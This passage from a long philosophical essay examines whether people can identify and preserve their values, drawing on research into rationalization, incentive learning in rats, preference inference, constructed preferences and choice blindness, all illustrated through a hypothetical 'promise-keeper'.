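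This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve her own values by explaining her habits. The promise-keeper might settle on an explanation of her loyalty because her friends would approve of it, and then adopt the values it contains.

In his reply, *Rationalization as representational exchange* (2020), Cushman accepts that people often rationalize in this self-serving way, and distinguishes it from a "self-benefitting" kind that improves their reasoning. He allows that a single mechanism might produce both kinds. He notes that psychologists have mostly looked for bad effects, for example by studying people who rationalize violence, and asks what they would find if they studied people who rationalize charitable acts.

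As evidence for the helpful kind, Cushman cites a commentary by Wim De Neys on a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. People who get it right by intuition often cannot say why at first, but they find a sound explanation when they think about it. Anyone can check the answer to this puzzle, but the promise-keeper may have nothing to check her explanation of a desire against. A self-serving explanation may feel as convincing to her as a useful one.

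Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) point out in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* that someone who keeps explaining her behaviour could count the same impulse many times. Suppose a woman walks her dog along the road instead of the river, partly because of impulses she is unaware of. She explains this by deciding that she is afraid of the river path. The next day, the old impulses remain, and her fear adds to them. Her reluctance is again stronger than her fear can explain, so she concludes that she is more afraid than she thought. If the original impulses had a combined strength of 3, her fear could grow from 3 to 6 to 9, although nothing about the river had changed.

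She could avoid this by remembering that her fear came from the impulse, and not counting the impulse as new evidence. But someone who believes a useful fiction thinks her fear came first, so she has no reason to make this correction. A value learned from a habit could grow in the same way, until the person cared about it far more than the habit warranted.

Stanford and colleagues also cite their own finding that people think a child left alone is in more danger if the parent has gone to meet a lover than if the parent has gone to work, even though the child's circumstances are identical. Here people fit their factual beliefs to their moral judgements, which makes those beliefs less accurate. Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalization is useful largely because it makes people's motives coherent, so that others can predict their behaviour and will want to cooperate with them. Cushman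 welcomes this as an additional benefit. But the promise-keeper could become just as predictable by adopting a simple set of desires that left out everything she found hard to explain.

Other commentators doubted that people change their desires much at all. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, participants rated holiday destinations. The experimenters then randomly picked one of two destinations that a participant had rated equally, such as Greece and Thailand, and led the participant to believe they had chosen it unconsciously. Participants afterwards rated that destination slightly higher. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer put the increase at 0.08 points on a six-point scale, and Cushman puts it at 0.06. Dahl and Waltzer consider the two ratings practically indistinguishable. They also note that most of the Fijian mothers told interviewers they thought the forbidden foods were risky,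 so the mothers may not have been merely following a norm.

Cushman replies that a random choice contains no information about holidays, so a sensible person should learn very little from it. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, but cannot say why, has more to learn by trying to explain the feeling. This is a reasonable explanation of why the effect is small in the laboratory, but it isn't evidence that the effect is larger elsewhere. Cushman calls for experiments on how often, and how much, the helpful kind of rationalization shapes people's thinking.

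### What rats learn by tasting

Experiments on rats suggest that an animal's planning can also acquire values through direct experience of a thing, without the animal explaining its own behaviour. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied whether a change in an animal's needs immediately changes its goal-directed actions, which it performs because of the outcome it expects and not just out of habit.

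In one design, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made them hungry and gave them the lever again, but this time it delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn about the food during the test. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry pressed less after a large meal only if they had previously eaten the food while full.

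Aversions followed the same pattern. Rats pressed a lever for a sugar solution and then received an injection that made them ill, which normally puts rats off what they have just tasted. When the experimenters later returned the lever, again without any reward, the rats pressed it less only if they had tasted the solution again since the injection. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. A rat must experience how good or bad an outcome is in its new state before that value affects what it does to get the outcome.

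If people are similar, a change in what someone likes or needs may not affect her plans until she encounters the thing again. She could spend years saving for a holiday by the sea and realize only when she arrives that she no longer enjoys it. Arguments might then be a poor way to carry values over. The promise-keeper might learn more about her attachment to her childhood home by spending a weekend there than by listing reasons for and against selling it. This fits the suggestion in the comments on Dai's post that people grieve for each place separately and may have to revisit their other values one by one too.

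The experiments do not show that people always need such encounters, since people can also learn from descriptions and imagine things they have not tried. The experiments also concern outcomes whose value depends on a bodily need, so an experimenter can tell when a rat's behaviour is out of date. Nobody has a comparable standard for loyalty. For some values, the right kind of encounter may never be possible. For example, the promise-keeper can visit the lake and see how she feels, but she will never find out whether her friend is pleased that she came.

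### Telling values from errors

Cushman compares rationalization to inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a computer program infers from someone's actions what rewards they are pursuing. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values if the person may be irrational. They write about AI systems that learn what people want, but the promise-keeper faces the same difficulty when she tries to learn values from her own habits.

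One model describes a person using a reward function, *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

Suppose the promise-keeper can either go to the lake or stay at home, and she goes. Two very different agents would do the same:

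| Agent | Value of going | Value of staying | How the agent chooses | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest value | Goes |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest value | Goes |

The reversed values and the reversed method of choosing cancel out. In general, if −*p* is the planner defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Nobody would seriously believe that the promise-keeper wants to stay at home and always does the opposite of what she wants, but nothing she does could count against it, because both kinds of agent would act the same way in every possible situation. More observation would not help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

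Other descriptions fit her behaviour equally well. She might care about nothing and have a planner that sends her to the lake whatever the rewards are. Or she might always want to do whatever she does in each situation, so that she never makes a mistake. For any set of values, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This measure does not separate the two agents in the table, because a programmer can turn either description into the other by adding two minus signs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

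A preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. Once a program specifies everything the promise-keeper does, it needs only a very short addition to describe her as wanting to do all of it, or as wanting nothing. A believable description has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that believable descriptions are therefore more complex, but they do not prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little space.

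Cushman's formula avoids the anti-rational agent by assuming that people with a given desire tend to act in ways that satisfy it. This assumption is sensible, but it can tempt people to find a value behind every habit. A man who drinks every night could conclude that he values drinking more than his family. To avoid that conclusion, he needs some further reason to treat his drinking as an error.

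Mindermann and Armstrong call the extra assumptions "normative" because they concern which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot establish them. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. However, such judgements vary between cultures, and a person's assessment of her own values can depend on the order of the questions she is asked. Her opinion about which of her actions are mistakes is therefore useful evidence, but not a fixed standard.

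Looking at how a person reaches a decision, as well as what she does, may help identify her values. In another appendix to the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to decide whether to call, which means matching his bet, or fold. She might want to win money, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win. In this hand, the outcomes have exactly opposite values under the two aims. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she will probably win, she seems to want the money. If she calls because Bob's behaviour suggests that she will probably lose, she seems to want to flatter him. Alice is rational in both versions, so the example does not rule out the anti-rational agent, but it shows how opposite values can lead to the same action through different reasoning.

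This method works only if the observer knows what the steps mean. The promise-keeper may feel a pang when she thinks of staying at home, but to learn from it she has to know whether it is grief, guilt or fear of gossip.

The problem gets worse when a person changes. The forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. Flipping the switch might be like brain surgery that forces the machine to act against its values, like release from an annoying social obligation, or like a change in what gives it pleasure. The machine's complete program is compatible with all three. Suppose the promise-keeper would have gone to the lake before she adopted the trust rule, but stays at home ten years later. The rule may have overridden her loyalty, freed her from a burden, or changed what she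 cares about, and her behaviour is compatible with each explanation.

One commenter objected that the machine no more has values than a pen that retracts its tip when someone presses a button. This is a good reason not to attribute values to everything that moves, but the promise-keeper does care about things, so she cannot dismiss the question this way.

Another commenter proposed assuming only that people learn. Suppose a toddler repeatedly has to choose between a cupcake and a cricket. At first she eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If people generally get better at obtaining what they want, her later choices are a better guide to her preferences than her earlier ones, and her smiles become evidence too. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and it seems plausible for choices that people make often. But the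 toddler's tastes must also stay roughly the same while she learns, since otherwise the trend might only show that she has come to like cupcakes. The promise-keeper could use this method to learn from years of lunches and loans, but it would help her less in deciding what to do with a friend's ashes, since she will probably face that choice only once.

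## The view that there is no settled set of values to carry over

The most sceptical position is that many questions about the promise-keeper's values have no answer until she faces a choice or somebody asks her. If so, nobody can say exactly what a faithful transfer of her values would be, because some of them are not yet settled. Most of the views discussed so far assume that her loyalty is already for something, and they differ on how she could find out what it is. In that respect she would be like the toddler, whose choices between cupcakes and crickets can reveal what she likes only because she likes one of them before she chooses.

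### Prices from a random number

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering a question or making a choice, instead of consulting one she already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to develop this idea. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes one of its best-known demonstrations. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, such as computer accessories, wine and chocolates, without mentioning the prices, which averaged about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is unrelated to the products' value. They then stated the most they would pay. The answers had consequences, because a random device picked one of the two to decide whether a sale went ahead.

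The table divides the students into fifths by those two digits and gives the average of the highest prices they said they would pay for four of the products.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Third fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
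| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Yet the students with the highest numbers would pay more for the trackball than those with the lowest numbers would pay for the keyboard. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". The sample was small, at 55 students in one class, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

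They explain the pattern by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so neither range settles whether she should accept it. If she happens to say yes to the average bottle at $25, her answer becomes a precedent, and the rare bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her. Her later answers will seem to come from stable preferences, but a different first answer would have led to a different but equally consistent set.

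The promise-keeper's table of losses may have the same weakness. She rated staying at home with the ashes as an 8, on a scale she had never used. If a friend had first asked whether it was worse than a 2, she might have said 3. The trust rule would then have scored 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 instead of 1.6 and beaten the rule of always keeping promises (0.72), though the wishes rule would still have come first.

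### Whether people discover their preferences with practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people do have stable preferences and discover them with practice. If this "discovered preference hypothesis" is right, the students gave erratic prices because they were new to the task, and a random number should affect people's prices less as they gain experience.

Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, then asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine trials, they then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, but those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had been asked about 10. The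 gap did not shrink significantly over the nine trials.

Competition did not remove the effect either. In another experiment, 53 students bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to sounds. Bids moved closer together within each group, but groups that had started with a low number did not converge with those that had started with a high one. Students who had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per sound, while those who had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents.

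This is evidence against a quick version of Plott's hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against a slow version, because nine trials in 25 minutes is not much practice and the experimenters deliberately chose something with no market price. A slow version could still hold for the promise-keeper's lunches and loans, but not for the ashes.

The participants' valuations may also have been only partly arbitrary. In one of the experiments, 90 students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The random number that had shifted their prices did not significantly affect this ranking. The students may have known how much they disliked the sound without knowing how to price that dislike in dollars.

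The problem also arises without money. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people to choose between the sound and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade, a sports drink. On average, people whose first question mentioned one minute of sound preferred the sound to the drink until it lasted 82 seconds, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes preferred it until it lasted 162 seconds. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers report that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

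Few people value a trackball for its own sake, so these experiments bear only indirectly on people's deepest values. But they make it plausible that someone could know a promise to a dying friend matters more than a lunch date and still have no settled view about how much to give up to keep the promise.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had not made those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The approach resembles Brandt's and Railton's use of an idealized self, although economists usually apply it to choices about things like diets and pensions.

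In one experiment, people choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the wording of an offer to make so much difference. But the gap does not show whether $3.12 was too low or $7.12 too high, or whether there was a correct figure at all.

Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning might not give a person a settled set of values. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he knows that the position of the food is irrelevant to its value. But he may find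 that nothing he knows determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. He still feels drawn to whichever item is more prominent, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

A critic could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner could then make up a preference where he had none, "arbitrarily if necessary". Infante and colleagues reply that this invented preference was hardly hidden in Joe all along.

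They also doubt that the psychology of reflection supports the idea of an inner agent. If reflection evolved later than intuition and mainly helps when intuition runs into difficulty, there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. This strengthens Dai's doubt that a person's consequentialist part already holds all her real values.

Infante and colleagues had criticized the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification, and he answered them in *On the Econ within* (2016). He argues that we can identify some of Joe's real preferences without supposing that an agent inside him weighs everything up. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do.

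In their reply, also called *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe Joe differently. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures and spontaneity have a place in life. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted having to settle for the fruit if he had brought too little money. If Joe were asked which setting brings out his true self, his answer could also depend on where he was. Hausman's other suggestion, to measure preferences in an unbiased setting, has the same problem. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one but name a higher price for the other, and neither method is obviously biased.

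This reply succeeds if Joe's judgements are as evenly balanced as Infante and colleagues stipulate. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is probably different. If he wants to be free of the drug when he is at work, with his children or lying awake, and wants it only while the craving lasts, he has a much better claim than Joe to know what he prefers. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying extra for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing.

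*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way, by understanding purified preferences in terms of structural rationality, or coherence. This avoids the implausible assumption that people have an inner agent who reasons flawlessly. But Joe could become coherent by revising his preferences in either direction, just as Ravi could with his clashing beliefs about taxes.

### Carlsmith on idealized selves

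The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised related doubts in 2021 about using idealization to determine what is valuable. He examined a view he calls "idealizing subjectivism", which he had been inclined to accept. It holds that something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would have certain attitudes toward it after being idealized in some way, and that it is valuable *because* she would have them.

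He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of its code reserved for its goal. They could make Clippy cleverer and check that this line hadn't changed. They could also find out what Clippy valued by reading the line, without idealizing Clippy first. People have no such line. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, and idealization is supposed to produce something definite from the mixture. Nobody can require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because until it has finished there is no definite set of values to compare with the result.

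The promise-keeper therefore needs another way to tell improvement from brainwashing. Carlsmith's example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. If she knows it would do this to her, she now thinks it would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had opened her eyes. If her idealized self must have full information, it seems she has to read the book. If she relies on her present opinion of the book, she treats that opinion as beyond criticism. She may also be as conflicted about how to reflect as she is about what to value.

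She could ask what her idealized self would think of the book, but this is circular, because she first has to decide whether idealizing her includes reading it. It also isn't enough to pick a procedure that she would approve of after going through it, since, as Carlsmith points out, someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could well approve of the brainwashing.

The procedure may also have no single result. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light but cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. The present Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies. It is unclear what would determine whether the larger mind has seen something precious or gone wrong. Another version with the same information might disagree with both because it learned things in a different order. Carlsmith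 also finds no natural place to stop the procedure. If ten copies of him should check each step of his reasoning for a thousand years, he sees no reason not to have a hundred copies do it for longer.

He calls his third worry passivity, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and then she gets full information. She should now do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But she would try to do what she should, so her reasoning is circular. She could break the circle by simply deciding, but she has learned to treat every decision as an attempt to match a verdict from somewhere else.

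Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing throughout their reflection. Idealized selves then become advisers, and each person decides how far to trust them. He says he would listen to a ghostly version of himself that could visit any place or time but was not much cleverer than he is. He would trust it less if it became harder to recognize. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self, even if every reasonable procedure leads to it.

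One commenter concluded from this that people who are very unsure what they value have little to lose from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions could lose something they think is worth fighting for. By this reasoning, the promise-keeper could safely explore what she owes to the dead, since she is unsure about it, while taking more care with her loyalty to living friends.

One objection is that the business students also created their valuations by choosing, and it would be odd to say that their choice made a keyboard worth $56. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of how creating a value differs from picking at random. He suggests that a person who creates a value is not left indifferent between the options, but the students were presumably not indifferent either.

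We can separate the cases better by asking whether the person would stand by her valuation if she learned where it came from. Carlsmith discusses the idea that an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as any two digits would have worked on the students. But he notes that people's attachments to their home towns are similar, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The promise-keeper can know this about her childhood home and still love it, while a student who learned that her identity number had set her price would have little reason to stand by it. This is close to the test that Korsgaard finds in Hume, and it works only for someone who knows how she came to value the thing.

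### Gaps in a person's values

Even if people create their values, a change in those values could still be a loss, unless they had been unsettled on every question. If a promise-keeper had a settled concern for her friends, then in ceasing to care about them she could be losing something, not just creating herself differently.

*Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* also describes a more limited kind of indefiniteness, which Dai calls the Partial Utility Function Problem. A utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are, may give no score in some cases, as Dai's does when enormous numbers of people are involved. Someone with such gaps can still have definite preferences about lunches, loans and her sister's secrets.

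This gives "faithful" a partial meaning. Let *D* be the set of cases in which her values are definite, let *v*(*x*) be the value she gives to case *x*, and let *w* be the new procedure she is thinking of adopting. The new procedure preserves her values if

*w*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

Outside *D*, *w* can give any answer without contradicting her. Many procedures will usually meet this condition, and she can choose among them without losing anything she had. But if *w* differs from *v* inside *D*, the procedure changes something she cared about. The change may still be justified, for instance if she valued a friendship only because she believed a lie, but not on the grounds that her values were never settled.

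Her values may also be partly definite, as the students' prices were. Suppose, again with invented numbers, she can say only that keeping her promise about the ashes is worth between 2 and 9 units of trouble. If the drive would take up a dull afternoon, worth 1 unit, she should go. If she would have to miss her sister's wedding, worth 12, she should stay. If she would lose a weekend's pay, worth 5, her values do not settle the matter, and she can do either. The trust rule would let her stay at home even to save a dull afternoon, so she would lose something by adopting it, although nobody could say exactly how much. But if her range started at 0, because she had no clear reaction to the case, the trust rule would be one acceptable way to fill the gap.

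Carlsmith can accept much of this. He notes that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes. He also thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so these would be mistakes for him, however much they differed about other things. The promise-keeper could similarly regard a change as a loss if nearly every version of herself that she had reason to trust would regret it.

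The promise-keeper will find it harder to tell where the gaps in her values are. Dai adds that his utility function might return "essentially random extrapolated values" in unfamiliar cases instead of indicating that he doesn't know. The business students seem to have done something like this when they named prices to the dollar, though "I don't know" might have been more accurate. She therefore cannot assume that her values are definite wherever she has an answer. She could ask herself the same question in different ways and on different days, starting once from a high number and once from a low one, and rely only on the answers that stay roughly the same.

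The promise-keeper should also be careful about which hard case she decides first. In one of their experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students about three unpleasant sounds. They mentioned 10, 50 and then 90 cents to some students, and the same amounts in reverse to others. To hear the last sound, those who had started at 10 cents wanted 45 cents on average, even though they had just heard 90 mentioned, while those who had started at 90 wanted 63. If the promise-keeper decides about the ashes on a day when the drive looks especially long, she may treat her next promise to a dying friend the same way and believe she is following a principle she has always held.

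## Whether explaining a preference changes it

The promise-keeper has scored her rules, guessed at the motive behind her loyalty, and told her friends why she won't sell a damp house. Each time, she put a preference into words and treated the words as a record of it. She can find out what she values this way if explaining a preference doesn't change it, but if it can, some of the values she keeps as she becomes more rational may be ones she acquired while writing.

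Watson identifies a person's values with what she would say in a calm and honest moment, so his view requires her explanation to report values she already has. Cushman can accept that she often invents the explanation, because he thinks adopting invented reasons is useful. Those who think intuitions contain more than anyone can state would expect explanations to distort them. Those who deny that she has settled values would expect her to make some up as she explains.

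### Jams and posters

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with small matters of taste. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who adapted the experiment for teaching. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their major.

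*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader article taken from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports the students' agreement with the experts as correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Students who had written about their majors averaged 0.55, and those who had given reasons averaged 0.11.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute seems to have worked differently from analysing reasons, by making the students' judgements more moderate, so that the courses seemed more alike.

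Agreement with experts is an odd test of a preference, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake by eating it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and use a better test, which is whether people are happy with their choices later.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters, two of paintings and three humorous. Twenty-two first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters from 1 to 9, and the experimenter let each one pick a poster to take home.

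| Poster | Rating, no reasons | Rating, reasons | Chosen, no reasons | Chosen, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's irises | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet's water lilies | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Of the women who had not given reasons, 20 out of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by telephone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale centred on zero, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26. The women who had given reasons had, on average, rated the poster they went on to choose slightly higher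 than the others had, so they had not been less keen to begin with.

### Reasons that are easy to state

Wilson and colleagues think people can often judge well what they like without knowing what produces the judgement. When somebody asks them why, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone who likes a Monet might say that a few of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject, because those things are easy to say. She then adjusts her opinion to fit these reasons. Some weeks later she has forgotten them and looks at the picture in her usual way again.

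Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone judges posters by their mood, which is hard to describe, and their wit, which is easy. She gives the Monet 9 for mood and 1 for wit, and a cat 2 for mood and 8 for wit. Normally, mood has a weight of 0.8 and wit 0.2:

- Monet: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4
- Cat: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

While she explains herself, the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7:

- Monet: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4
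- Cat: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2

After she takes the cat poster home, her old weights return and she values it at 3.2. She could have made this mistake without saying anything false about either poster.

The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. These counts suggest a preference for the humorous posters, but women who gave no reasons clearly preferred the paintings. The favourability of a woman's reasons also correlated strongly (0.93) with her later ratings, but this correlation would also be high if her reasons simply reported how she felt. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because the experimenters assigned the women to them at random.

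One result fits less well with the idea that explaining causes regret by changing people's choices. Women who gave reasons and still took a painting should then have been as happy as women who took one without giving reasons, but they were less happy (−0.11 compared with 0.27, after adjusting for how much they had liked their posters beforehand). Some may have switched from one painting to the other, or explaining may have spoiled their enjoyment in some other way. The groups are too small to tell.

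If the account is broadly right, explaining changed what some of the women wanted for long enough to affect a choice, but their old taste survived. This is a problem for the strongest version of the view that people form preferences only when asked, because the women seem to have had a usual way of judging pictures to return to. It is also a problem for Watson, because a woman who took the cat picture may have been calm and honest when she explained why she liked it, so one such moment is not enough to establish what she values.

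The danger for the promise-keeper depends on what she does before the effect wears off. If she lists the house's faults on Sunday and her attachment returns by the end of the month, making the list harms her only if she accepted the offer in the meantime.

### How strong the evidence is

Newell and Shanks, in the MIT Press Reader, suggest that the students in the jam study may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought someone would check. Wilson and colleagues had guarded against this in the poster study. They told the women they would not have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter later threw the pages away. The women put their ratings through a slot in a box and chose their posters alone. They may still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves, but that is part of what the theory predicts.

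Newell and Shanks also point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons. By then they may have confused the flavours and relied on whatever was easiest to remember. Five students in an early version of the experiment gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to be sure, but if this is right, the other students disagreed with the experts partly because of memory rather than because they gave reasons.

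A more serious weakness is that the studies are small. The statistics in Wilson and colleagues' report give a difference in later satisfaction of about 0.73 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. That is 30 per group here, and Wilson and colleagues had 20. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because an estimate closer to the true effect would usually have been too small for them to detect.

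The effect of explaining a preference could be real but smaller than the jam and poster studies suggest, as seems to be the case with another of Schooler's findings. In 1990, he and a colleague reported that people who described a bank robber they had seen on video were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than people who had listed American states and capitals. *Registered Replication Report*, which describes two sets of attempts to repeat that experiment, notes that more recent studies suggested a substantially smaller effect.

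### Explaining choices that nobody made

In ordinary life, it is hard to catch someone giving a false explanation of a preference, because nobody else knows the true one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly switching the faces afterwards. The participant then explained her choice while looking at the face she had rejected. Participants failed to notice even conspicuous switches, and gave reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

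According to the British Psychological Society, the explanations of switched choices were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those of real ones. Johansson told the Society's digest that later interviews confirmed the effect was real, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say that something was odd.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this work as a continuation of a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people often cannot observe what causes their judgements, and report a plausible cause instead. Choice blindness supports their argument, because the reasons a participant gives for choosing a face cannot explain a choice she never made.

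It is less clear what the experiment shows about preferences. A participant who says she picked a face for its smile may like the smile and be wrong only about having picked that face. If she found the two faces almost equally attractive, she had little preference to report or alter. The promise-keeper can learn from her that an explanation's being fluent and heartfelt is weak evidence that it is accurate.

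*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing that a mistake about a choice can change a preference. It found that people rejected an outcome they wanted, with high confidence, if they had reached it through an incorrect action. This mistaken rejection then affected their later preferences. Something similar might happen if the promise-keeper's sister misheard her and told the family that she had decided to sell the house. If the promise-keeper came to believe it, she might grow less fond of the house.

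This experiment concerns false beliefs about one's own choices, which a person could acquire without explaining anything. It is also easier to mislead someone about which face she preferred than about her political attitudes. Those are connected to how she has voted, what her friends think and what she has said in public, so she has many more opportunities to notice that an opinion is not hers. But once she accepted the opinion, the same connections might make her more likely to keep it.

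### Whether thinking less would help

Wilson and Schooler concluded from the jam study only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making," but many people have taken it to mean that they should think less and trust their unconscious minds. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues went much further than Wilson and Schooler. They argued that people make better complex choices when they turn to something else and leave the problem to unconscious thought, which they believed had a far greater capacity. In one of their studies, 60% of participants chose the best of four cars after being distracted, compared with 25% after thinking carefully, which is no better than guessing.

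Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested this with 399 psychology students, under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. The students read about four cars or four apartments, each with twelve properties. The best option had nine good properties, two had six, and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, not a significant difference. The researchers calculated that this result was about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if the theory's predictions were correct.

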